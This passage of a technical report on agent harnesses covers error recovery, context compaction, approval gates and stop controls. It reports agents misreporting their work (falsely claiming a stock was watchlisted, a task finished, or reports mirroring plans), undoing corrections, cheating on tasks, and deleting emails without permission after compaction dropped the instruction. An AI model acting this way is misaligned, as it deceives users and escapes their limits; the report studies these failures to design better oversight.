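*OrchestraBench* (2026) shows a similar split in a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on chains of arithmetic. When a tool failed, the agent did the calculation itself and recovered in all 30 trials. When the same test had a business setting, it recovered in only 70% of trials. It never recovered from misleading material in its context, conflicting results from subagents, or an action taken too early. Retrying under the same conditions reproduced the error.

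### SecondChance

Researchers planted the faults in all these tests. Dokme and colleagues wanted errors that agents make on their own, so they had ten open-weight models attempt 487 tasks from three existing benchmarks. In τ²-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer of a phone company or a bank. In BFCL, it handles a scripted series of requests, and in AppWorld, it works with personal apps. A program compared the agents' changes with reference solutions and flagged 1,886 possible errors. A fixed procedure selected 129 of these, and the researchers saved the conversation and the state of the software just after each one.

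Some errors cannot be fixed, so the researchers classified each error in advance by whether an agent could fix it. They called 57 errors fixable because they had corrected each one themselves on the saved state using only permitted actions. They called 15 impossible to fix because the software's code ruled out a correction, and left the other 57 as unknown.

The standard for a correction is strict. In one case, a user asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it ordered one share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading software can cancel an order but can't delete it, so nothing can return the order book to its original state, even though a real customer might be happy with a cancellation.

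Models then continued from the saved states with four levels of help:

- **None.** The model received only the history.
- **Notice.** It also received one sentence stating that an earlier action was a mistake.
- **Location.** The message identified the action.
- **Repair plan.** The message also described what the action had changed, how to undo it if the researchers had found a way, and when to involve the user.

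The ten open-weight models ran on all 129 errors, and two OpenAI models ran on the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL, for 5,760 runs in total. For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error, leave protected data intact and pass the task's original test. If the task had a user, the agent also had to achieve the user's goal, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the user about the mistake before or after correcting it.

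| Help | GPT-6.1-sol, error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol, complete recovery | All 12 models, error corrected | All 12 models, complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model at every level. With a plan, it completely recovered from 54% of the τ²-bench and BFCL errors that the researchers had shown to be fixable. Six of the 12 models did so for less than 10% of these errors.

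The location helps little because the model could already read the action in its history. The model still has to work out what the action changed and how to reverse it, and only the plan provides that information.

One case is the roaming error mentioned earlier, where a phone company's agent turned on roaming for the wrong line. To recover, the model has to turn it off again on that line, finish what the customer asked for and tell the customer about the mistake. When given the location of the error, GPT-6.1-sol corrected the setting and then reported the mistake, in 14 model calls. It took 18 calls when given the plan, which was to explain the mistake and ask before correcting it. After errors of this kind, some weaker models made matters worse by turning on roaming for the same line again or buying data for it.

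Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol usually corrected errors without asking the customer, so developers who want an agent to ask first have to tell it to. In repeated tests on the fixable τ²-bench errors, it recovered completely in 32 of 54 runs when it had the error's location but no plan. Only 2 of those 32 would count under a stricter rule that also required the customer to agree before the correction, compared with 43 of 44 with a plan.

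Whether a run corrected its error was a poor guide to whether it finished the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of the 38 τ²-bench errors but didn't achieve the user's goal in any of those runs. In AppWorld, 84 runs passed the task's test, but 40 of them left the original error in place, which in some cases was a duplicate payment. Of the 84 BFCL runs that corrected the error with the help of a plan, 13 later undid the correction.

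These results have several limits. Ten of the 12 models have open weights, and each model ran only once on each error at each level of help. The errors all came from open-weight models, so GPT-6.1-sol always inherited another model's history, and it might do better or worse with its own. The selected errors also all changed stored data, so a false statement, such as the note about Japanese law, would not have qualified.

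### Agents with their own mistakes

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate desktop applications, mainly on the agents' own errors. The researchers examined 619 failed runs to find the action that caused each failure. They then restarted the agents from 2,250 saved states, each taken at that point or up to 25 steps later, without mentioning an error.

Half of the errors took at least 17 steps to become visible, and 60% became visible only at the final step. In one run, a user asked for their usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished.

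Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of noticing errors, at 44.0% when it took over a task five steps after the mistake, but it completed none of those tasks in three attempts. GPT 5.5 had the best completion rate, at 25.5%. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised the error and 12.2% when it didn't. This agrees with the SecondChance finding that knowing about an error is not enough to repair it.

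The completion rates are low partly because the agents had already failed these tasks once. They also aren't comparable with Dokme and colleagues' rates, because Hu and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

Training can help a model notice its errors. After Hu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 8,577 examples of recovery, it noticed 35.2% of its errors, up from 19.9%. The share of tasks it completed after an error rose only from 0.2% to 1.9%.

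Sah and colleagues tested lost replies in UndoBench. These fall between a reported failure and a silent error, because the agent's only information is that the call failed. Skill at the task doesn't guarantee recovery. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks when no fault occurred, and recovered in 46.7% of those cases when one did. Under the rule that repeated failed calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 recovered only about half as often as the Llama models.

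Two of the multi-part tasks in UndoBench show why checking the state often didn't help after an interruption. In a code-repository task, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. In a file-upload task, the storage service did not show which parts had already arrived.

There is some evidence that newer models are better at noticing and repairing their errors. Without help, GPT-5.5 corrected none of the fixable τ²-bench errors, with three runs each, while the newer GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error in half of its runs. On BFCL, the improvement was smaller, from 6 to 14 of 57 runs. These tests did not include the strongest models available in December 2026, which may do better still. But GPT-6.1-sol corrects far too few of its errors for a task manager to rely on it to do so without help.

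### What the harness should do instead

The evidence favours giving most error detection and repair to ordinary code and leaving the model the parts that need judgement. The simplest step is to report silent failures to the model. When Kaynar and colleagues replaced incomplete data with a message that the data was unavailable, and changed nothing else, wrong answers stated as fact fell from 35.2% to 16.0% and correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%. If a tool expects 200 rows and gets 100, the harness should report the shortfall in the result. Developers will probably have to build this themselves, because in October 2026 Woo and colleagues examined common programs for serving models and routing requests and found none that adds explanations to failed tool results.

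Other errors need a check on the agent's work. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor in which a stronger model watches the run after an error appears. Before the final answer is accepted, a program checks whether the figures in it appear in any tool result and recalculates simple totals. If a check fails, the agent gets an instruction and one chance to revise the answer. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

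An earlier version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was invented, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. When data was incomplete, the final version reduced wrong answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In most of those runs, no error message appeared, so the monitor did not intervene.

Once a check has found an error, the harness should give the model a specific repair, or carry out the repair itself if it can. Dokme and colleagues compared these options on 18 BFCL errors with ten models, for 180 runs per option. The models fully recovered in 3 runs without help, 27 with a repair plan, and 33 when the plan included the exact calls to make. When the harness made those calls itself and added them to the history, 83 runs succeeded.

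The harness should check the repair when the model makes it and again at the end of the run, because the model may later undo it. In 20 of the 180 runs, models undid even the harness's own correction at least once.

Finally, the user should learn about the error, and the agent can't be relied on to mention it. In runs without a plan on the fixable τ²-bench errors, GPT-6.1-sol told the user 74% of the time, but no other model did so more than 6% of the time. An agent that admits an error may not have fixed it. In runs with a plan on the same errors, gpt-oss-20b acknowledged the error 61% of the time and never corrected it. It is safer for the harness to compile a list of errors and corrections from its own log and attach it to the result.

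In the battery run, a program could search each law's cited pages for words such as "draft" or "proposed". When it found one on the Japanese page, the harness would send the subagent the passage, the false note from step 30 and an instruction to correct the status. The harness would then discard the comparisons that relied on the note and have the planner write them again. Before the email went out, the program would confirm that the report no longer described the draft as law in force. If the email has already gone out, the harness should tell the consultant which claim was wrong, so that the consultant can correct it with the client.

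## Keeping the plan and findings when the context window fills

A run that never crashes may still have to resume, because its history can outgrow the context window. Suppose the Chinese subagent in the battery run has a window of 200,000 tokens and reads laws and ministry notices that average 25,000 tokens each. Its eighth step, which is step 80 of the whole run, fills the window, and the subagent has nine steps left. The event log holds every result, but the harness can't fit another document into the prompt until it shortens the history, and the model must then continue from what remains. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

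### Longer windows and searchable stores

Google's Deep Research postpones the problem with its million-token window and searchable store. Google says a session can involve hundreds of pages. If a page averages 3,000 tokens, the window holds about 330. To recover earlier text, software searches the store and adds relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This works well for a follow-up question about, say, Germany's collection targets, but probably less well for standing instructions. A search for Chinese penalties is unlikely to retrieve the client's request for confidentiality, because the two have almost nothing in common.

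Models also recall information less accurately as the window fills. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) calls this gradual decline "context rot". Anthropic attributes it to the n² pairs formed when a model relates each of n tokens to every other, and to training data that contains fewer long texts than short ones. The company expects windows of all sizes to have this problem for the foreseeable future.

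### Ways to shorten a history

| Method | What the model receives next | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Only the latest messages | The original request and the early findings |
| Clearing tool results | The messages, with placeholders for old results | Details that the agent never wrote down |
| Summarising (compaction) | A summary of the history, usually by the same model | Anything the summary leaves out |
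| Notes and progress files | Files the agent wrote as it worked | Anything missing from the files |
| Retrieval from the full log | A short history and a way to read the log | Nothing permanently, but it may not know what to look for |
| Fresh model with a handover | An empty window and a written note | Anything missing from the note |

Harnesses often combine these methods. Claude Code, for example, adds the five most recently opened files to its summary. Anthropic considers clearing old tool results one of the safest options, since an agent rarely needs to see the raw text again. Before clearing a page's text, a research agent should save the key figures, source and date.

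In 2025, Anthropic found that compaction alone wasn't enough for Claude Opus 4.5 to build a complete web application. The agent tried to do too much at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, it would see that a lot had already been built and declare the job finished. To fix this, Anthropic had the agent write a list of features in the first session, more than 200 in one example, all marked as failing. In later sessions, the agent worked through the list a little at a time and recorded its progress in a file.

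Starting again with an empty context window can also correct a model's behaviour near the limit. In March 2026, Anthropic explained that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as the window filled, and that compaction didn't prevent this. Clearing the window and starting a new agent with a structured handover solved the problem, but used more tokens and added delay and complexity. Opus 4.5 largely didn't wrap up early, so Anthropic removed the resets. Developers therefore need to retest this part of a harness whenever they change models.

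### A handover at step 80

Suppose the harness replaces the Chinese subagent with a fresh model at step 80. The table shows two possible handover notes. The client, Norvik, and the legal target are invented.

| Part of the note | Enough to continue | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Report China's recycling rules to the planner, for Norvik, a phone maker | The same |
| Lithium | Recyclers must recover 85%. Source: ministry notice of March 2021, read at step 74 | Recyclers must recover 85%. Source: ministry notice |
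| Penalties | Two searches found nothing; no conclusion yet | The same |
| Next steps | Look for a newer notice, then research exports and penalties | Research exports and penalties |
| Client's restriction | Never use Norvik's name in a search or an outside message | Missing |

The second note contains nothing false, and a person skimming it would probably approve it. But its reader has no reason to suspect that the 85% target is out of date, and might search for "Norvik battery exports China". *Always-On Agents* warns that condensing a record can delete the exact date or identifier that a later action needs, even though the summary still scores well on general recall tests. A harness can prevent some of these losses by rejecting any finding without a dated source.

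A handover can also pass on a mistake. In *Claude for long-horizon tasks*, a talk about Anthropic's work, Martin (2026) described an agent playing Pokémon that recorded its location wrongly. Using those notes, it fell through the same trapdoor in all five attempts. A separate process corrected the error by comparing the notes with records of earlier sessions.

Keeping the full log makes such checks possible. In Managed Agents, the service described earlier, compaction changes what the model receives but leaves the log intact. The harness can fetch any part of the log, so the Chinese subagent's successor could reread the ministry notice from step 74. The log helps less with the client's restriction, because nothing in the second note would prompt the model to look for one.

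### StructAgent's record of progress

Another approach is to maintain a compact record throughout the run, which avoids a rushed handover when the context window fills. The record in *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains the current subgoal's requirements, useful values such as file paths and web addresses, and verified evidence. Each requirement is marked as pending, verified or invalidated.

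A planner reads the record and chooses a subgoal, an actor attempts it, and a verifier examines the result. Only the verifier's decision can change a requirement's status, so the actor can't get a task marked complete just by claiming to have finished it. A new model can continue from the record without rereading the whole history. In the battery run, the lithium target would stay pending until the verifier had checked the notice's date and looked for a newer one. The requirements cover only the current subgoal, so a developer would need to add a permanent entry for Norvik's restriction.

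On OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks in desktop applications, StructAgent raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B from 31.6% to 62.2%, but that of the stronger MiniMax-M3 only from 75.2% to 78.9%. Another framework, Agent S3, brought the Qwen model to 60.2%, so most of Qwen's gain may come from features that good frameworks share. The comparisons also test the complete system, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the record and how much from the verifier. The gains were especially large on office tasks, where software can inspect the finished spreadsheet or document, which is easier than verifying a claim about Chinese law.

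### What summaries leave out

Summaries tend to lose conditions on how to do a task more often than the task itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. One model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another judged whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints overall. They lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, 36% of the instructions on how to work, and 37% of the instructions on what to leave alone.

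Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. The same researchers gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.9 rules and the tenth omitted 1.9, although the prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so it can't recover a rule that has been lost. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The loss didn't explain the cheating, which began before the first compaction.

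In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much heavier losses. They inserted one constraint into the first user message of long histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, and tested several ways of shortening them. On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but in research runs only about 5% did. Keeping just the last five turns preserved almost none.

The lower figures probably reflect weaker summarising models and the constraint's position at the start, since constraints near the end usually survived more often. Research agents often receive their instructions at the start. Labelling the constraint as important raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summariser, which is still too low to rely on.

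Ordinary task scores can fail to show these losses. In tests by Salle and colleagues, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the harness compacted the context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex was more sensitive to the threshold, scoring 0.38 at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above when reproducing research papers.

Using a cheaper model to write the summaries can also lower scores. Claude Haiku 4.5's summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score on the same papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but made no clear difference to Opus 4.6's. Saving the complete history to a file didn't improve any model's score. The paper-reproduction results cover only three papers, with two runs for each configuration.

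The researchers attribute this to the benchmarks having a fixed goal and leaving the agent's work on disk, where the agent can reread it. A user's restriction, however, may exist only in the conversation.

Newer models seem to continue better after compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that on the web-search test BrowseComp, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of that improvement may come from better searching. On a related test, giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%.

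### The deleted emails

In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to the posts that Willison (2026) reproduces. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman (2026), in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the same arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

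Yue says the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. No published log confirms this, but Wang and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a different model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't.

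In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks with rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. No model broke a rule while it was in the context, but after one compaction they broke 30% of the rules. In a closer check of 81 compacted sessions, the agents broke 40% of the rules that compaction had removed and none of those it had kept.

Whether a model broke the rule depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which one acted on it. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of sessions when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. Most violations were of company-specific rules. Models still refused to disclose a customer's social security number after losing the rule against it, presumably because of their training. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so a harness with longer summaries should see fewer violations.

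### Instructions outside the summary

Instructions, limits and approvals therefore belong in a separate store, and the harness should insert them into the prompt after every compaction, reset or crash. Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rules were in an ordinary user message, but caused no extra violations when they were in the system message, a block of instructions that the harness preserves word for word. Reinserting the rules after each compaction brought violations back to zero and took about 47 tokens.

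To fill the store, Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any constraint into a list, which the harness added after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints. On a test with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the constraint rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. For a few critical restrictions, it would be safer to have the user enter them in a dedicated field on the request form or confirm the list.

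The harness should also revoke entries that no longer hold, such as the old entry about Norvik's name if Norvik later allows the agent to use it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which, once facts had reversed, memory that only added entries did worse than no memory, while revoking contradicted entries preserved accuracy. Each entry should also record who issued it and what it covers, because in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, condensed memories kept a claim but dropped the source's limits on its use. Subagents start with empty context windows, so the harness has to give them the relevant entries too.

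An agent can still break an instruction that is in its prompt. In the inbox experiment, repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining 13 may have occurred because some summaries had already turned the task into one of deleting emails. The harness should therefore enforce the most important limits before it carries out a tool call. In the battery run, a few lines of code could block any outgoing search that contains Norvik's name, even if the handover note had left out the restriction.

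## Letting people watch, approve and stop a run

Code can block a search that contains Norvik's name, but the consultant, who has closed the laptop, has to decide whether the recycling dataset is worth the money and whether the report is ready for the client.

Running a task in the background makes it harder to supervise. In a live chat, the user reads each answer and can correct a mistake before asking the next question. In the battery run, the subagent for Japan writes its false note at step 30, and another 90 steps may pass before anyone reads it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that agents acting with less oversight have more chances to misread what users want.

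Agents can also produce more work than anyone can review, a problem that *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes for long software and research tasks. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens during the Navier–Stokes work. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 740 years to read them all, assuming a token averages three-quarters of a word.

But unlike a live chat, a task manager keeps a full record of what the agent did. It also saves the state after every step, so it can pause the run between any two steps and wait days for a decision without losing work or keeping a worker busy.

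### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined sessions with Claude Code and nearly a million tool calls by agents that customers had built. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

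Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the work, but have moved from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in. It acknowledges other possible reasons for the pattern, since experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings push new users towards approving everything. Software is unusually easy to test, whereas checking a claim about Japanese law takes nearly as much expertise as making it.

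The study provides less evidence about people who have left the screen, because its interruption figures come from interactive sessions. The median turn in those sessions lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted much more than 40 minutes. A consultant who turns on automatic approval and closes the laptop is not approving or monitoring the steps.

Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, so there was less supervision where the work was harder to check. These figures are upper limits because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

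Results can improve even as people intervene less. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes.

### Watching a run

A status of "in progress" doesn't give people enough information to supervise a run, as the developers with stuck Deep Research runs discovered. A useful progress view for the battery run would show the status of each of the six countries, when each active subagent last finished a step, the money spent, and all outside actions, finished or pending. It would also show the judgements that much of the report depends on, such as "Japan: law in force", with a link to the source page.

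The agent's summary can't replace the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of real coding sessions, drawn from a collection of 5,851. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the types of action. Reports on sessions that later needed human correction were no more or less complete than the others, so a report's completeness doesn't help identify those sessions.

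A good summary leaves out most steps. The method also matched each statement to at most one action, so "I ran the tests" counted once however often the agent had run them. The more worrying finding is that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it did. A supervisor especially needs to know about these departures, so the harness should compile a list of them from the log.

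Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusion about how often the reports were false. The model that checked the agents' claims had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader rejected, which suggests that a model should be tested before it is used to audit reports.

Giving people the whole log doesn't work well either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the log's record that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart held only two. Participants found the step lists long, repetitive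 and hard to pick up again after doing something else.

The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, though a study of 12 people could easily have missed a modest gain. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than without the display. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

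The trace for a research report should probably be organised by claim instead of by time. Clicking on the sentence about Japan would open the passage the subagent read, with the word "draft" above it. The link should open a saved copy, because a live page may appear without the filters and sorting the agent had applied (*HANSEL*, 2026). The trace should also list searches that found nothing and sources the agent never opened, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues identify as hard for users to review. Seeing an empty search would have alerted the user to the false claim that Britain has no penalties.

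A complete record also creates a privacy problem. The log of the battery run contains Norvik's name and plans. The consultant may read all of it, but engineers at the company that runs the service normally shouldn't. They can diagnose most stalled runs from the step types, times and error codes. In Anthropic's study, privacy rules similarly kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's classifications.

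Under this limit, an engineer sees only "page opened, note written" and can't detect the mistake about Japan. If engineers need the text, the manager should ask the user first and record who read it.

### Approving the plan

Correcting a run before it starts wastes the least work. Google's Deep Research lets users do this through an option called "collaborative planning". If the developer's program turns the option on in its first request, the agent returns a research plan instead of a report. The user can then ask for changes in further requests with the option still on. A request that turns the option off or omits it approves the plan and starts the research, so a program that omits it while the user is still making changes will start the research too early. Each round is a separate background run that ends when the plan is ready, so no worker has to wait while the user reviews it.

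A plan would show the consultant that the planner had taken "battery recycling" to mean car batteries. It wouldn't reveal the mistake about Japan, which comes later, and the agent may have good reason to change the plan after reading some sources. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research in which helping to plan didn't lead people to trust agents appropriately. Some products therefore add a later check. Devin, a coding agent, asks users to approve its plan and then the finished code, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

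### Approval gates and fatigue

An approval gate pauses the run before a particular action. If there is a gate before every step, people soon stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval fails.

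*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a long series of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. A task manager shouldn't treat 50 quick approvals as permission to skip the next approval request.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions when given five requests, but only 30% when given 300 (the figures are invented). A gate that sends all 300 actions for review then stops 30% of the harmful ones. A gate that sends only the five riskiest-looking actions, and misses a fifth of the harmful ones, stops 72%. The selective gate does better as long as it forwards more than a third of the harmful actions.

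Approval gates suit irreversible actions because these are rare. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls by customers' agents were irreversible, or about one in a run of 120 steps. The battery run has two, the order and the email. If the consultant had to approve every step and took five minutes each time, this would add more than four hours to the 52-minute run.

An approval request should describe what an action will do, not just the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a routine-looking request to run an installation script, where approval can authorise anything hidden in the script. Before approving the dataset purchase, the consultant needs to know the edition, price, seller and refund terms.

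*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action sometimes doesn't contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose the dataset's licence allows only internal use. The consultant approves the purchase, and later approves an email sending the finished report to Norvik. Each action looks fine alone, but together they give Norvik data the consultant has no right to share. The request to approve the email should therefore mention the licence.

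A refusal also needs an explanation. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents usually look for another way to do the task after a refusal. That helps if the consultant thinks this seller is too expensive, but not if Norvik has refused to pay for any data. A comment box beside the "no" button would let the consultant give the reason.

### What to store with an approval

| Stored item | For the dataset order | Problem it prevents |
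|---|---|---|
| The exact action | The full request, including seller, edition and price | The agent gets consent for one order and places another |
| The approver | The consultant, with the time of the decision | Someone without authority over the budget approves the order |
| An expiry time | 24 hours after the decision | A run that wakes next week acts on old consent |
| A use limit | One order, tied to its idempotency key | A restored agent uses the approval again |
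| What the approver saw | The refund terms and licence | The terms change before the order goes out |

The harness should compare the stored request with the one it is about to send, because the action a user approves can differ from the one the software executes. For the email, the stored request should include a fingerprint of the report. If a subagent corrects the Japanese finding after the consultant has approved the email, the fingerprint no longer matches and the harness has to request approval again.

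Researchers have found that restored agents can use one approval twice. To prevent this, the harness can mark the approval as used in the same database operation that records that the order is about to be sent. If the worker then crashes, its replacement is allowed to resend the identical request with the same key, because that only completes the first use, but it is not allowed to place a new order.

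The subagents can keep working while the order waits for an answer. The planner should never treat silence as consent to a purchase, so if the consultant hasn't answered by the time it starts the comparison, it should write the report without the dataset and mention the gap.

Suppose the consultant approves the order on Monday but the run doesn't resume until Thursday. The approval may no longer be valid by then, as can happen with a checkpoint in Zhang and Liu's design. Before placing the order, the manager should check that the approval hasn't expired, that the consultant still has authority over the budget, and that the price hasn't changed. It should also check the agent's login because, as *Always-On Agents* warns, a stored credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to expire. If any check fails, the manager should ask the consultant again.

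### Steering a run

Users often want to correct a run without ending it. Anthropic found that users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and changed the requirements in another 5%.

Suppose in minute 28 the consultant asks the agent to cover labelling rules too. The manager saves the instruction in the log and delivers it to the planner between steps, so it doesn't interrupt a tool call. The subagents for South Korea, China and the United States are still working and can add the topic. Those for Germany, Britain and Japan have finished, so the planner has to give them a short extra assignment. The planner also adds six open items to the plan, one per country, so the run can't finish with labelling rules for only half the countries.

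The planner should also reply with its understanding of the change, for example "labelling rules for all six countries, about 12 more steps", while the consultant can still object. The instruction belongs in the protected store with the other limits and restrictions, because a later summary might drop it.

### Stopping a run

A task manager's recovery mechanisms can restart a run that someone has stopped. If the stop button only kills the worker, the lease expires within a minute and another worker continues the run.

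The manager has to save a stop order before doing anything else and keep it outside the snapshots, because restoring an older snapshot would otherwise set the run back to "running". The harness checks for a stop order before every model call and tool call. The manager passes the order to all subagents and refuses to start new ones. The recovery code also checks for it before reassigning a lease, retrying a step or acting on a timer. Only a person with the right authority can lift the order.

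A check still leaves a small gap, because a stop can arrive after the check but before the tool call. For actions with side effects, the harness can close most of this gap by using a single database operation that writes the "about to order" entry only if the run hasn't been stopped. An action then can't go out unless its entry was written before the stop. An entry with no result marks an action that may still take effect.

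Suppose Norvik cancels the project in minute 34 of the battery run, just after step 90, and the consultant presses "stop" on a phone. The findings for three countries are complete, and the other three subagents have each taken 11 of their 17 steps. The machine running the American subagent failed ten seconds earlier, but the manager hasn't detected this yet. The seller never confirmed the dataset order, so its outcome is unknown.

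| Seconds after the stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The manager saves the stop order with the consultant's name, sets the run to "stopping" and confirms this to the phone |
| 1 | The harness is about to send a search for the South Korean subagent, finds the stop order and doesn't send it |
| 9 | The model finishes a response for the Chinese subagent, asking to open a web page. The harness saves the response but doesn't open the page |
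| 40 | The American subagent's lease expires. The manager would normally put the work back in the queue, but it finds the stop order and cancels the work |
| 41 | No subagent is active. The manager sets the run to "cancelled" and sends the consultant the findings so far, with a warning about the dataset order |

The separate "stopping" state matters because for 41 seconds the manager can't accurately report that everything has stopped. If the American subagent's machine had only frozen and later resumed, its old lease number would keep its results out of the database, and the stop order would prevent any new action.

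The manager still has to check with the seller whether the dataset order went through. If it did, the consultant decides whether to request a refund. The manager shouldn't request one automatically, since that would be a new outside action in a run that a person has just stopped. For a coding agent, the manager must also shut down the sandbox, or programs the agent started may keep running after its loop ends.

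A pause works the same way but leaves the run in a waiting state so the consultant can resume it. After a full stop, it is safer to start a new run from the saved findings, with new approvals.

### Emergency brakes and fewer interruptions

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must not continue working on their own after their authorisation expires. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model should fail a task if finishing it would break a rule. Microsoft hadn't yet trained any model on the draft and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027.

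Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, went further in an essay on 10 October, calling for an "emergency brake" so that an authorised person can always pause or shut down a model mid-task (The Straits Times, *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI*). He argues that the brake shouldn't depend on the model detecting its own mistake, and that the controls should sit outside the model (Business Standard, *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls*). He also wants readable, tamper-proof evidence of every meaningful action, so that people can reconstruct a result without relying on the model's own report (The Indian Express, *Satya Nadella’s AI safety plan*, 2026).

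Nadella's version is more useful for a task manager than the draft code, which describes how a model should behave when someone tries to stop it. A harness that blocks tool calls after a stop order works with any model, including one never trained to accept shutdown.

Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when they run longer without interruption, but the research on approval fatigue also supports this view.

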